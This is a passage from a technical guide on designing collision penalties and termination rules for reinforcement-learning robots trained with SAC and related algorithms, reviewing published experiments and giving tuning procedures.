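Errors in the estimates can also raise the penalty. The 2023 algorithm never lowers its record of the highest value, so one large overestimate early in training can raise the penalty for the rest of the run. Anyone who uses such a rule with SAC should log the penalty throughout training and cap it. The rule that Thomas and colleagues use is safer in this respect because it depends on observed task rewards, which don't change when the penalty does.

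### What happens when designers vary the penalty

The clearest sweep of fixed penalties comes from Ni, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control*. Three simulated agents had to cover three landmarks within 25 steps without coming too close to one another. Covering the landmarks earned 10, and a collision ended the episode with a penalty λ. In the first version of the task, the agents had to finish as quickly as possible, and the discount factor was 0.99. Ni and colleagues prove that the optimal policy solves this task if

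λ > 10 · γ^(t_c − t_max),

where t_c is the shortest time in which the agents could cover the landmarks if collisions didn't matter, and t_max is the time limit. In other words, a penalty at the last possible moment must still outweigh a goal reward at the earliest one. With a limit of 25 steps, this minimum can't exceed 12.9. In the second version, the agents had to make as few moves as possible, there was no discounting, and the minimum was 10.

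Ni and colleagues compared a penalty just above the minimum with one ten times smaller and one ten times larger, using three seeds for each.

| Task | Penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Finish quickly | 1.25 | More collisions |
| Finish quickly | 12.5 | Best overall balance |
| Finish quickly | 125 | Few collisions, but more failures to cover the landmarks and longer times |
| Make few moves | 1.05 | More collisions |
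| Make few moves | 10.5 | Best overall balance |
| Make few moves | 105 | Few collisions, but more moves |

The larger penalties did harm even though the agents had trained for 30 million steps without any collision limit before the comparison began. They would probably harm an untrained agent more. The agents in the comparison chose between five discrete moves, however, so the exact range may not carry over to a robot trained with SAC to steer continuously.

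Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) ran a similar test in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, using a cart that balances a pole. They subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever the pole leaned or rotated too much, and repeated the training with penalties of different sizes. They use the test to support their view that a fixed penalty makes it awkward to balance performance and safety, because a very small penalty may not make the agent avoid risk, while an excessive one can make it too cautious to explore.

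Their own method was much less sensitive. It trains a separate critic to predict future violations and penalises the actor only when the prediction exceeds a limit:

actor's loss = −Q_reward + κ · max(0, Q_cost − 0.1).

In a task where a four-legged robot had to stay below a speed limit, learning curves were almost identical for all sufficiently large values of the penalty weight κ. Zhang and colleagues used κ = 5 in every task. In the speed-limit task, this loss alone reduced the share of steps with a violation from 95% to 5%, and the return fell from 1,382 to 1,016. Adding a second stage that corrects each action before the robot carries it out cut violations to 0.6%, with a return of 966.

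One likely reason for the low sensitivity is the separate cost critic, which keeps the penalty out of the reward estimates. Another is that the actor incurs no penalty where the predicted cost is below the limit. But Zhang and colleagues tested different values of κ with the second stage switched on, which may have hidden some of the harm from a poor choice of κ.

These experiments, and the slower learning that Thomas and colleagues saw at larger penalties, support a penalty somewhat above the theoretical minimum. They don't establish a universal upper limit. Ni and colleagues got worse outcomes when they changed the penalty by a factor of ten in either direction, which suggests that the useful range can be narrow.

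### A procedure for setting the penalty

The first step is to estimate H. In a simulator, the designer can save the last 50 or so states before each collision, restart from each of them and try the strongest evasive actions, which for the wheeled robot are full left and full right turns. If every attempt from a state fails, that state is probably irrecoverable. The estimate of H is the longest time that any attempt from these irrecoverable states delays the collision. If it is close to 50 steps, the designer should also test earlier states. The test should cover many collisions, because a small sample can miss the longest delay.

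Next, the designer computes the minimum penalty from the range of rewards per step. The range should include progress rewards and time penalties but not the collision penalty. It can leave out a goal reward that the agent can't collect once a collision is inevitable.

With SAC, the range should also include the entropy bonus. At a temperature of 0.2, the wheeled robot's average bonus is about −0.2 per step. If the robot receives no other reward before a collision, the formula gives a minimum terminal penalty of about 23. At a temperature of 0.01, the minimum is about 1.2. If the program tunes the temperature automatically, a short trial run will show roughly where it settles.

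If the episode continues after a collision, the designer should compare the total rewards of whole paths instead. The total penalty for the shortest collision that still lets the agent take a shortcut has to exceed what the agent gains from that shortcut. The designer can get a reasonable estimate by driving a few paths by hand and adding up the rewards along each one.

The sweep can then start just above the minimum and increase the penalty by a factor of about three each time, since steps of ten are too coarse given the results above. For the wheeled robot with terminal collisions and a low temperature, suitable penalties would be 2, 6, 20, 60 and 200. At these penalties, approaching the goal is worthwhile if the risk of a collision is below 83%, 63%, 33%, 14% and 5% respectively, according to the break-even formula from the section on exploration. One run below the minimum is also useful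 because it shows whether the penalty affects collisions at all.

As in the test with the penalty off, each run should start from scratch, and each penalty size should be tested with several seeds. Reward scaling based on the largest return should be turned off.

For every penalty, the designer should report the goal rate and the catastrophe rate separately, with the results for each seed. The number of test episodes also matters because, at the 95% confidence level, an agent with no collisions in 100 episodes could still have a true collision rate as high as 3%. After 1,000 episodes without a collision, the upper limit is about 0.3%.

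The best penalty is the smallest one that makes the catastrophe rate acceptable while the goal rate stays high. If the goal rate collapses before the catastrophe rate is low enough, a finer sweep between the penalties on either side of the collapse may find a usable value. If it doesn't, the designer has to change something other than the size of the penalty.

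## Choosing what happens after a collision

Besides setting the penalty, the designer has to choose what happens after a collision. The program can end the episode and reset the robot, let the robot drive on and apply the penalty at every step of contact, or let it drive on but store each collision with the terminal flag set, as if the episode had ended there. The table compares these designs for a wheeled robot that drives through the middle of the obstacle, with a penalty of 10.

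| Design | Value of the step that makes contact | What enters the replay buffer |
|---|---|---|
| End the episode | −10 | One collision, then a new start |
| Continue, with a penalty at each step | About −331 | About 40 collisions, then the drive beyond the obstacle |
| Continue, with each collision stored as terminal | −10 | About 40 collisions, then the drive beyond the obstacle |

Storing collisions as terminal keeps the penalty small without losing the later driving data. In the obstacle task, it would raise the break-even risk of an attempt from 2.4% to 50%. But every action deep inside the obstacle then has the same value of −10, so the critics can't learn the quickest way out.

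### Collision budgets

*Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?* tests this design with SAC. A simulated robot drove through a cluttered map using laser range readings. It received +10 for reaching the goal and −10 for a collision. On all other steps, its reward was proportional to its progress towards the goal. Training lasted 50,000 steps, with episodes of up to 200 steps.

In the baseline, the first collision reset the robot. With a collision budget of K, the robot stayed where it was after a collision and kept trying to reach the same goal, until the Kth collision triggered a reset. In both cases, the program stored every collision as terminal.

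If the step after a collision was another collision, the program stored it as terminal too. If the robot got free, the program left that step out of the buffer and stored the following steps as usual. According to the paper, the critics shouldn't learn from recoveries because a collision ends the trial in testing. This suits a robot whose task is over once it touches something, but a robot that has to back away and carry on would need the recovery steps.

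For each of ten seeds, the trained agent attempted 50 navigation tasks, and any collision counted as a failure. With a budget of two, the success rate was 0.96 in the training map, compared with 0.93 for the baseline, and 0.80 in an unseen map, compared with 0.74. Those differences amount to 15 and 30 more successes out of 500 attempts. The gain in learning speed was clearer, as agents with a budget of two needed at least 36.7% fewer steps than the baseline to reach success rates of 50%, 70% and 80% in both maps.

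Larger budgets worked less well, and with a budget of 50 the success rate stayed below the baseline throughout training. *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?* attributes this to the robot getting stuck against an obstacle and filling the buffer with nearly identical collisions. To reduce this repetition, the paper also tests a filter that discards a collision if the robot's heading has changed by less than 3 degrees since the previous one. In the runs with this filter, collisions made up about 0.4% of the data before filtering at a budget of two, and about 10% at a budget of 50. A batch of 256 would contain about one collision at the smaller budget and 25 at the larger. After filtering, both shares were below 1%. The filter also cut the gap between the best and worst budgets in the unseen map from 9.4 to 4.6 percentage points.

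### The same penalty with dense and sparse rewards

The baseline, SAC with a terminal penalty of −10, reached the goal in 93% of its test drives, so that penalty doesn't by itself stop SAC from learning. Guerrier and colleagues used the same goal reward and penalty and trained for 100 times as many steps, but got a return near zero.

The two tasks differ in several ways. The successful robot earned a reward for progress, its collisions had a value of −10 instead of −331, and it could slow down or stop. Any of these could explain the different outcomes.

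Hao's experiments with a robot arm combine a dense reward with a continuing penalty. With a penalty of 0.2 per step of contact, SAC reached the target without a collision in 99.2% of test episodes, averaged over 20 seeds. With a penalty of 10 per step, twice the bonus for reaching the target, PPO still succeeded without a collision in 90.2% of episodes. Its collision rate was 1.0%, compared with 6.5% at the smaller penalty.

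| | Reward only at the goal | Reward at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Collision stored as terminal, penalty 10 | Not tested in these studies | SAC learned the task |
| Continuing penalty of 10 | SAC failed | PPO learned the task |

A dense reward therefore seems to help an agent learn despite a penalty, but the penalties were less similar than the table suggests. A pillar was 6 centimetres wide and the arm moved up to 5 centimetres per step, so the penalty for crossing one could be as little as 10 or 20. The penalty for crossing the obstacle in the wheeled robot's task was 400. An informative experiment that is easy to run but still untested would be the original obstacle task, with its reward only at the goal, and with collisions stored as terminal.

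Penalising a wide area around an obstacle can make an agent reach its target less often, even with a dense reward. When Hao added a penalty for coming within 80 millimetres of a pillar, SAC kept a clearance of 54 millimetres instead of 8. But two of the 20 seeds reached the target in fewer than half of their episodes, which contributed to a drop in the average success rate from 99.2% to 85.5%. In a separate test, doubling the weight of this penalty stopped three of ten seeds from learning to reach the target.

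### When crashing saves reward

The incentive to crash may explain why the collision rate rose to 100% in Hao's preliminary runs with terminal collisions. Hao doesn't give a cause, but at each step the arm received a penalty equal to its distance to the target plus 0.05, and a terminal collision ended those penalties.

Suppose an agent loses 0.5 at every step. At γ = 0.99, its total discounted loss from continuing forever is 0.5/(1 − 0.99), or 50. If a collision carries a penalty of 0.2 and ends the episode, the agent loses far less by crashing immediately than by continuing without reaching the goal.

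A rough calculation with Hao's reward gives the same ordering. Assume that the arm starts 0.4 metres from the target. Three outcomes then have these discounted returns:

- Staying at that distance for the full 100 steps returns about −29.
- Crashing after five steps returns about −2.4.
- Reaching the target in ten steps, with the bonus of 5, returns about +2.7.

Reaching the target is the best policy, but an untrained agent can't do it reliably. If its failed attempts end with the arm no closer to the target than when it started, it has to succeed in about 84% of attempts before trying is better than crashing. Crashing could therefore be a local optimum that the agent finds early and doesn't leave.

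This explanation is an inference, and the layout of Hao's task could also explain the result. A straight line from the start to any target passes through at least one pillar. An arm that heads straight for the target would therefore collide every time, and termination would stop it from seeing what lies beyond the pillar. Looking at individual episodes would help distinguish the two explanations. An agent that crashes to avoid losing more reward should take the quickest route to a pillar wherever the target is, while one that is trying to reach the target should hit whichever pillar is in the way.

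Kobayashi's hanging robot learned to trigger its own cut-off, which shows that the incentive to crash exists in at least one task. The progress reward in *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?* avoids this incentive, because wandering yields a net reward of about zero and a collision subtracts 10.

A designer who wants to keep both the negative rewards and the termination can raise the penalty. With a loss of 0.5 per step, a terminal penalty just above 50 makes crashing worse than any amount of wandering. A penalty this large is less likely to keep the agent away from the goal here than in the obstacle task, because an agent that stays away also loses up to 50.

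### What termination hides from the agent

Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, provide some theory for ending episodes at a violation. They take a task with a limit on total cost and change it so that an agent that exceeds the limit moves to a permanent end state and receives a fixed termination reward. They prove that if this reward is low enough, the best policy in the new task is also the best policy that respects the limit in the original one. When ordinary rewards are negative, a termination reward of zero may not be low enough, which is the problem described above.

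Early termination can also save data, because the agent doesn't have to learn how to act in states it should never enter. For small deterministic tasks, Sun and colleagues compare worst-case regret, the reward an algorithm loses while it is still learning. With S states in total, of which S_c are catastrophic, the regret without termination is at least

S/(S − S_c + 1)

times the regret that a suitable algorithm can achieve with it. The obstacle covers about 22% of the wheeled robot's arena, which would give a factor of about 1.3. This is a modest saving, and the proof assumes that an agent can't leave a catastrophic state, whereas the wheeled robot can drive out.

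The drawback of termination is what Sun and colleagues call limited state visitation. In a maze with lava, a random agent whose episodes ended at the lava visited a much smaller area than one that could ignore it. They considered TD3, an off-policy algorithm related to SAC, unsuitable for such tasks on its own, so they added a learned summary of the agent's recent experience to help the policy generalise to other states. A simpler response is to start episodes in many places, including beyond the obstacles. A small collision budget also helps, because the robot stays near the difficult spot and may get past it.

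### Ending only part of the future reward

Termination seriously hinders learning when an agent must respect many limits. *CaT* (Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues, 2024) trained a four-legged robot with more than 60 constraints on joint torques, speeds, contact forces and walking style. An untrained robot is likely to break at least one limit at almost every step. When any violation ended all future reward, the trained robot's return was zero.

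Their method, Constraints as Terminations, removes only a share of the future reward, and a larger violation removes a larger share. For each limit, the program calculates

δ = p_max · min(violation / largest recent violation, 1)

and uses the highest δ among all the limits. It then multiplies the current reward and all later rewards by 1 − δ. The robot carries on without a reset. In SAC's update, this would turn the terminal flag d into a fraction between 0 and 1.

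Chane-Sane and colleagues used PPO with four seeds. On flat ground, their robot had a return of 683 and exceeded a torque limit 0.5% of the time. With a version of PPO that adds penalties for violations, the return was 593 and the robot exceeded a limit 8% of the time. For most limits, p_max rose from 0.05 to 0.25 during training, but for collisions of the knees or body it was 1 from the start. The experiment therefore supports partial termination for limits that the robot can't avoid breaking early in training, but doesn't show that it is better for collisions.

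A designer could still try it in the obstacle task by measuring how far the robot overlaps the obstacle. With p_max = 0.25 at full overlap, a path that cuts one centimetre into the edge would lose about 4% of its later reward, and a path through the middle would lose more than 99%. Without a separate penalty, all task returns would lie between 0 and 10, so the critics wouldn't have to represent values near −1,000.

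This would also change when the agent learns to avoid the obstacle. An agent that never reaches the goal has no future reward to lose, so collisions don't lower its return. Early in training, this removes the pressure to stay away from the goal, but it also leaves the agent with no reason to be safe until it can do the task. With a replay buffer, the program should store the size of each violation and recalculate δ when it draws a batch, because δ depends on the largest recent violation, which changes during training.

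### Why partial termination needs positive rewards

Chane-Sane and colleagues assume that rewards are never negative. But robot rewards usually include penalties, for example for using a lot of power, and multiplying the whole reward by 1 − δ shrinks these penalties too. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues, 2026) shows this problem in a four-legged robot with an arm, also trained with PPO, in simulated lunar gravity.

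Suppose a step earns 1 for the task and loses 3 for power use, a total of −2. If the robot also breaks a limit, the total rises to −1.5 when δ is 0.25 and to 0 when δ is 1, so breaking the limit improves the reward. This is likely to happen in practice because fast, forceful movements use more power and also tend to exceed the limits on torque and speed.

Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues solve this by replacing every penalty with a bounded positive reward for the opposite behaviour. For power P, they use exp(−P/μ), where μ is a constant, which is 1 when the robot uses no power and falls towards 0 as power increases. With no negative rewards, multiplying by 1 − δ can only reduce the return. Their robot never broke a hard limit, and it spent as little as a tenth of the time outside the soft limits that a robot trained without constraints did. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the positive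 rewards, so the main argument for them is the derivation.

Positive rewards can discourage an agent from reaching the goal if doing so ends the episode. A reward of 0.5 per step is worth 50 if it continues forever, so an agent would gain more by staying away from a goal worth 10. The lunar robot doesn't have this incentive because its task is to reach a pose and hold it. In a navigation task, the designer can let the robot stay at the goal and keep collecting reward, or make the goal reward larger than the value of waiting.

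SAC's entropy bonus can be negative enough to make crashing attractive, so a task reward of zero or slightly above zero may not remove the incentive to crash.

### Restarting just before the collision

After a full reset, the robot also has to travel all the way back to a difficult passage before it can try again. *SEA-Nav* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated four-legged robot that can restart from about two seconds before the collision. After a collision, the program ends the episode with a probability that rises from 10% to 50% as the robot gets better at reaching its goals. When an episode ends this way, the program restores the robot's earlier position and speed 80% of the time and otherwise does a normal reset. Each termination carries a penalty of 100 to keep the robot from exploiting repeated collisions.

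On the hardest maps, the restarts raised the success rate from 83% to 90% and reduced the share of trials with a collision from 8% to 5%. They made no difference on easy maps, where the robot always succeeded. Chen and colleagues used PPO and about 200 million training steps. The spread they report comes from repeating the tests, so it doesn't show how much the result would vary between training seeds.

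The restart has to be early enough for the robot to avoid the collision. When the wheeled robot is heading for the middle of the obstacle, it needs at least 11 steps to avoid it, so going back two seconds, or 20 steps, leaves some margin. If it went back only five steps, every retry would end in another collision.

With SAC, the program also has to store the collision as terminal and keep the robot's jump back to safety out of the buffer. Otherwise, the critics would learn that crashing returns the robot to safety. Restarts near obstacles are a poor choice for an agent that rarely reaches the goal, because they add more collisions to a buffer that already lacks goal data. Chen and colleagues reduce this risk by using few restarts until the robot reaches its goals more often.

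### Measuring how long contact lasts

If episodes continue after a collision, the total number of unsafe steps can be the same for ten brief touches as for one long scrape, even though the scrape may do more damage. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, propose a measure called expected maximum consecutive cost steps. They divide the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps in each episode by the episode's length, take the highest value in each batch of episodes, and average these values over a stage of training. In their example, two paths have similar total costs, but their longest unsafe runs are 8 steps and 3 steps.

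They tested several algorithms with three seeds each in a simple task where the highest reward lay inside a forbidden circle. In one version, SAC with a Lagrange multiplier had an average cost of 3.3 per episode after training, compared with 9.4 for a similar on-policy method. But SAC had longer unsafe runs during training. Its scores on the new measure, averaged over the worst tenth of the batches, were 0.62, 0.63 and 0.43 in successive thirds of training, compared with 0.46, 0.22 and 0.22 for the on-policy method.

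An unsafe agent can still get a low score. The on-policy agent learned to ignore the forbidden region and move straight through it, but this took only about nine of its 50 steps. Dividing by the episode's length can also mislead. For the wheeled robot, a 40-step crossing would score 0.04 in a 1,000-step episode but 0.5 if the robot reached the goal after 80 steps. The designer should also log the longest contact in steps.

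The same count can limit a continuing penalty. If the program ends the episode after five consecutive steps of contact and sets the terminal flag, a collision reduces discounted reward by at most about 49, instead of 331 for a full crossing. The penalty still grows with the length of contact, up to that limit.

### A rule for each reward structure

Before training, the designer should calculate the return for reaching the goal, wandering until the time limit and crashing immediately. Reaching the goal should have the highest return and crashing the lowest. The calculation should include the entropy bonus and treat the end of an episode the same way the critics' targets do. The right design then depends on the agent's rewards other than the collision penalty.

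| Reward structure | What to do after a collision |
|---|---|
| Reward only at the goal | Store the collision as terminal, with a penalty no larger than the goal reward to begin with. Try a budget of two or three collisions before a reset. |
| Progress reward that adds up to zero for driving in circles | Store the collision as terminal. A budget of two should speed up early learning; a very large budget can slow it. |
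| Negative reward at most steps | Let the episode continue with the flag off, or set a terminal penalty above the largest loss per step divided by 1 − γ. |
| Positive reward at most steps | End the future reward at a collision. Use partial termination for minor limits, and make sure that waiting isn't worth more than finishing. |
| Any of these, where damage grows with contact time | Use a continuing penalty with a dense task reward, and end the episode after a few consecutive steps of contact. |

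## Choosing when the penalty takes effect

A penalty that stops an untrained agent from learning may do little harm once the agent can do the task. Some designers therefore use a reward curriculum, which trains the agent on the task reward alone and adds the penalty later. Others adjust the penalty's weight automatically throughout training.

### Why the order matters

Suppose an agent reaches the goal in a share g of its episodes and collides in a share p. With a goal reward R and a total cost C per collision, the earlier break-even condition becomes

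C < gR/p.

By the earlier estimates, a robot that steers at random in the obstacle task reaches the goal in 2% to 10% of episodes and hits the obstacle in about 17%. The limit on C for that robot is between 1.2 and 5.9, so even a terminal penalty of 10 makes avoidance the better choice.

Now suppose the robot first trains without a penalty, until it reaches the goal in 90% of episodes and drives through the obstacle in 20%. The limit rises to 45. With a terminal penalty of 10, the robot still averages a return of 7, which it would lose by avoiding everything. It can also raise that return by steering slightly wider around the obstacle, a much smaller change than learning the route from scratch.

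A penalty that is too large can still be harmful when it is introduced later in training. A penalty of 400 per crossing would lower this robot's average return to −71, and avoidance would again look better. In the landmark task of Ni and colleagues, an oversized penalty did harm even when it was added after long training without a penalty.

### A two-stage reward curriculum

Freitag and colleagues divide the reward into a base reward for the task and a constraint reward for the desired behaviour:

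r = r_base + w · r_constraint.

The agent trains on r_base alone in the first stage and on the full reward r in the second. The program stores both rewards with every transition, so it can relabel all its old data with r when the second stage begins.

The program decides when to switch by checking how well the actor fits the critic. It computes the actor's loss without the entropy term, which is the negative of the critics' value estimate for the actor's own actions, and switches once this loss has stayed below a threshold for 20,000 steps. On the simulated control tasks the threshold was −50, so the critics had to value the actor's actions at more than 50.

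This is in effect a threshold on estimated return, so it depends on the scale of the rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the highest possible value is 100, so the SAC version switched at about half of that. Without a progress reward, the wheeled robot's values can't exceed 10, so a threshold of −50 would never trigger the switch. A critic that overestimates values could also trigger it too early.

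Freitag and colleagues added the curriculum to SAC and TD3. They trained each version for two million steps on 15 control tasks, with four seeds and constraint weights of 0, 0.5 and 1. The table shows average returns for SAC on six of the tasks, always scored with a constraint weight of 1.

| Task | SAC, w = 0.5 | With curriculum | SAC, w = 1 | With curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finger spin | −118 | 545 | −118 | 630 |
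| Walker run | −15 | 165 | −103 | 196 |
| Ball in cup | 851 | 851 | 407 | 853 |
| Reacher, easy | 834 | 831 | 834 | 839 |
| Cart-pole swing-up | 268 | 725 | −76 | −79 |
| Finger turn, easy | 384 | 28 | 293 | 11 |

The curriculum helped most where the agent could learn the task but the constraint hindered it. In finger spin, plain SAC never learned to spin the object at either weight. In reacher, the constraint did no harm and the curriculum made no difference. The finger-turn results varied so much between seeds that the apparent loss may be due to chance. Cart-pole swing-up failed with and without the curriculum at the higher weight. Freitag and colleagues report that a policy that succeeds in the first stage sometimes gets worse in the second, which may explain the failure with the curriculum.

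The TD3 version followed a similar pattern, rising from −80 to 561 in finger spin at the higher weight. On a simulated mobile robot with eight constraint weights between 0 and 1, the curriculum helped more as the weight rose. The SAC version kept a high success rate throughout. It switched after 477,000 steps on average, and the TD3 version switched after 170,000. Freitag and colleagues suggest that the later switch may have helped.

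To find out which part of the first stage mattered, they ran TD3 on three tasks and reset either the networks or the replay buffer at the switch. Resetting the networks lowered performance substantially, while emptying the buffer changed little. The main benefit therefore came from networks that had already learned the task and went on to collect useful data without the old buffer.

A later study, *Decoupling Task and Behavior* (Freitag, Åkesson and Haghir Chehreghani, 2026), weakens this conclusion. It repeated the test with SAC in two tasks, with two seeds. Resetting the networks disrupted training at first, but performance recovered to a similar level. It may have recovered because this study, unlike the earlier one, phased in the constraint over 200,000 steps, so a fresh network started on almost pure task reward and could relearn the task before the constraint reached full strength.

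### How far these results apply to collisions

The control tasks constrained the size of the agent's actions. This constraint term changes smoothly and applies at every step, whereas a collision penalty is rare and large, and it creates a sharp drop in value. The results support learning the task first, but the experiments didn't test this on catastrophic states.

Freitag and colleagues gave the mobile robot no collision penalty in either stage, although it could collide, because they found that such a penalty "mainly hinders exploration and does not lead to better final policies". They refer to empirical tests but show no data from them. Their appendix compares several base rewards. Adding a term for speed, action size or distance from the planned path made learning harder each time, but none of these comparisons includes a collision penalty.

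The penalty may have been unnecessary for another reason. A collision ended the episode, so the robot lost its chance at the goal reward of 100. Fifty steps from the goal, that chance is worth up to 60 after discounting, so the robot already had a strong reason to avoid obstacles. A designer whose task also ends on collision and has a large goal reward could try the same.

*Decoupling Task and Behavior* gives better evidence on timing. It compared three automatic switches with fixed switches after 250,000, 500,000 and one million steps, using SAC. Only the switch at 250,000 steps did noticeably worse, and it still beat training on the full reward from the start. The length of the transition mattered less. An abrupt switch gave results close to those of a gradual change over 50,000 to 200,000 steps, though longer transitions did slightly better.

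In four robot-arm tasks with a weight of 0.25 on the behaviour terms, the curriculum raised the average success rate from 62.1% to 97.6%. At a weight of 0.75, success was near zero with or without it. *Decoupling Task and Behavior* also cites work on autonomous trucks by Pathare and colleagues, who found a three-stage reward curriculum largely ineffective.

### Delaying a collision penalty

Wang, Lian and Zhang (2025), in *Collision-Aware Object-Goal Visual Navigation via Two-Stage Deep Reinforcement Learning*, delayed the collision penalty for a simulated robot that had to find objects in photo-realistic rooms using only camera images. For the first million episodes, the robot received no collision penalty while a separate network learned to predict whether moving forward would cause a collision. For the next two million, each collision carried a penalty of 0.5, and the policy received the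 frozen network's predictions as an extra input.

The table shows the share of test episodes in which one navigation model reached the target without a collision, averaged over five training runs.

| Training | Success without a collision |
|---|---|
| No collision penalty | 60.0% |
| Penalty of 0.1 from the start | 61.2% |
| Predictor only, no penalty | 60.2% |
| Penalty of 0.5 in the second stage only | 63.3% |
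| Penalty of 0.5 in the second stage, plus predictor | 65.3% |

Across seven pairings of model and dataset, the full method gained between 2.1 and 8.5 percentage points. Wang and colleagues attribute most of the gain to the two stages. But the delayed penalty was also five times the size of the one applied from the start, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of timing from that of size. A run with a penalty of 0.5 from the start would separate the two.

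They also tested four versions on a real robot, with 15 trials each. The version without a penalty never succeeded, single-stage training with a penalty succeeded once, two-stage training succeeded four times, and the full method succeeded 12 times. The difference between one success and four could easily be due to chance. The full method's advantage is probably due partly to hardware, because a laser scanner replaced the camera-based collision predictor in these trials.

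The agents learned with A3C, an on-policy algorithm with no replay buffer. No study described here has compared delaying a large collision penalty in SAC with applying the same penalty from the start.

### Letting the program set the weight

A Lagrange multiplier replaces the fixed schedule with a rule. The designer gives each catastrophic step a cost, usually 1, and sets a limit d on the average cost per episode. The agent maximises reward − λ · cost, and after each episode or batch the program updates the weight:

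λ ← max(0, λ + η(J − d)).

J is the average cost of recent episodes and η is the multiplier's learning rate. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes λ as a learned price that rises while J is above the limit and falls while J is below it.

In *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018) put this penalty into the reward that trains the critic. The critic learns fastest, the actor more slowly and the penalty weight slowest, so that the networks can adapt to each weight before it changes much. They tested the method with PPO on six simulated robots, which had to keep their average motor torque below 25% while moving. The learned weight started at zero. The table gives the return for three of the robots, with average torque in brackets.

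| Weight | Swimmer | Half-cheetah | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94 (30.4%) | 2,990 (37.8%) | 3,364 (24.6%) |
| 0.1 | 17 (32.8%) | 0 (13.9%) | 824 (13.6%) |
| 100 | 12 (2.4%) | −2 (13.9%) | 266 (17.8%) |
| Learned | 73 (24.0%) | 1,547 (26.7%) | 592 (25.2%) |

The same fixed weight affected the robots very differently. A weight of 0.1 stopped the half-cheetah from running, but a fourth robot, the ant, still scored 1,012 with it. With the learned weight, all six robots met the limit or came close, usually with a better return than with the fixed weights that met it. The walker was an exception because it met the limit without any penalty and scored far more that way.

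However, the fixed weights were a weak comparison because Tessler and colleagues tried only 0, 0.00001, 0.1 and 100. A finer sweep might have found good values between these.

Tessler and colleagues offer an explanation for the failures at large fixed weights. The task return is small early in training and grows as the agent improves, so a weight that would suit a trained agent dominates the objective of an untrained one. The agent may then focus only on the constraint and settle into a local optimum. They call this explanation plausible rather than proven. The half-cheetah's final scores are consistent with it, but we can't tell from them when the robot got stuck.

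The convergence proof doesn't rule out this outcome, because it guarantees only that, under certain assumptions, training ends with a policy that stays within the limit. A robot can stay within a torque limit by using no torque, or within a collision limit by circling in free space.

### A multiplier that grows before the task is learned

When λ starts at zero, the agent begins with the task reward alone, as in a reward curriculum. But the update to λ depends only on the cost, so the penalty grows whether or not the agent has learned anything about the goal.

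In the obstacle task, a robot acting at random touches the obstacle for about 5.3 steps per episode on average. With a limit of 0.1 steps and η = 0.01, the weight passes 10, the penalty with which plain SAC failed, after about 200 episodes. If the robot then stops touching the obstacle, the weight falls by only 0.001 per episode, because zero contact is only 0.1 steps below the limit. Returning to zero would take more than 10,000 episodes, but five million steps contain only about 5,000 full-length episodes.

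With a limit of zero, the natural choice for a catastrophe, the weight can never fall. Kim and colleagues attributed the −0.2 score of the SAC-based method in their navigation task to a weight that had grown too large in this way.

Milder versions of this delay make training oscillate. In *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe how the penalty weight (the multiplier) lags behind the policy. It is too low while the agent is becoming unsafe and too high after the agent has corrected itself, so the agent alternates between violations and excessive caution. A high learning rate for the multiplier makes the swings larger, according to the benchmark *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), and a low one slows convergence.

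Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, treat the update as a control problem. The ordinary rule adds up past errors, which engineers call integral control. They add a proportional term, which depends on the current excess cost and disappears when the excess does. They also add a derivative term, which reacts when the cost starts to rise. They report less oscillation and better results on Safety Gym.

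Later comparisons are less favourable. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between this method and an ordinary multiplier, even after considerable tuning. On one robot-arm task, none of the multiplier methods converged. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes a more general controller that also estimates and compensates for disturbances, and reports less oscillation in simulation.

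Zhang, Yang and colleagues instead combine SAC with a network that gives each state its own multiplier. They argue that a single weight can leave the agent too cautious in safe areas and still unsafe near hazards. The network is harder to stabilise than a single weight because it can assign high penalties to nearby safe states or lose the penalties it learned for states the agent no longer visits. They also add a penalty on the squared violation, which takes effect before the multiplier has adjusted, and report better safety and return than existing methods. None of these controllers checks whether the agent can do the task yet.

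### Extra faults in SAC

If SAC's critics are trained on the combined reward, changing λ changes their targets. *Constraints as Rewards* (2025) warns that this may make direct value estimates unstable, so it uses a critic that predicts a distribution of returns. Separate reward and cost critics avoid the shift in targets because λ then enters only the actor's objective.

A separate cost critic needs a lower bound. Costs are never negative, so a negative estimate must be an error, but an actor that minimises λ · Q_cost will favour actions with such estimates. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a run in which the estimate fell to about −800, although the true range was 0 to 100, and the return collapsed. Flooring the critic at zero fixed this.

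In the same paper, raising the actor's learning rate from 0.000005 to 0.0003 reduced the return to about zero on a task in which a simulated robot had to reach goals among hazards. Freitag and colleagues used the larger value in their own tasks. For the goal tasks, the paper also kept the multiplier at zero for the first 100,000 steps. It doesn't test that delay separately, but a delay is the simplest protection against a penalty weight that grows too soon.

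The program should measure J from recent episodes rather than from the replay buffer, because the buffer still holds collisions that the current policy no longer causes, and counting them would keep the weight high.

*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) uses the opposite schedule. The penalty weight starts high and falls by 5% whenever the worst of the recent episodes stays within the cost limit, so halving it takes 14 cuts. In a small grid world with pits, the paper's version of SAC met the limit after 1,000 episodes and still reached the goal. An agent that avoids everything would also meet the limit, so its penalty would shrink until approaching the goal was worthwhile again. It would still have to find the goal, though, and the starting weight and its lower bound may need tuning for each task.

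### A procedure for switching and ramping

The first stage is the same as the earlier test with the penalty off, so a second stage is worth planning only if the goal rate rises in that test.

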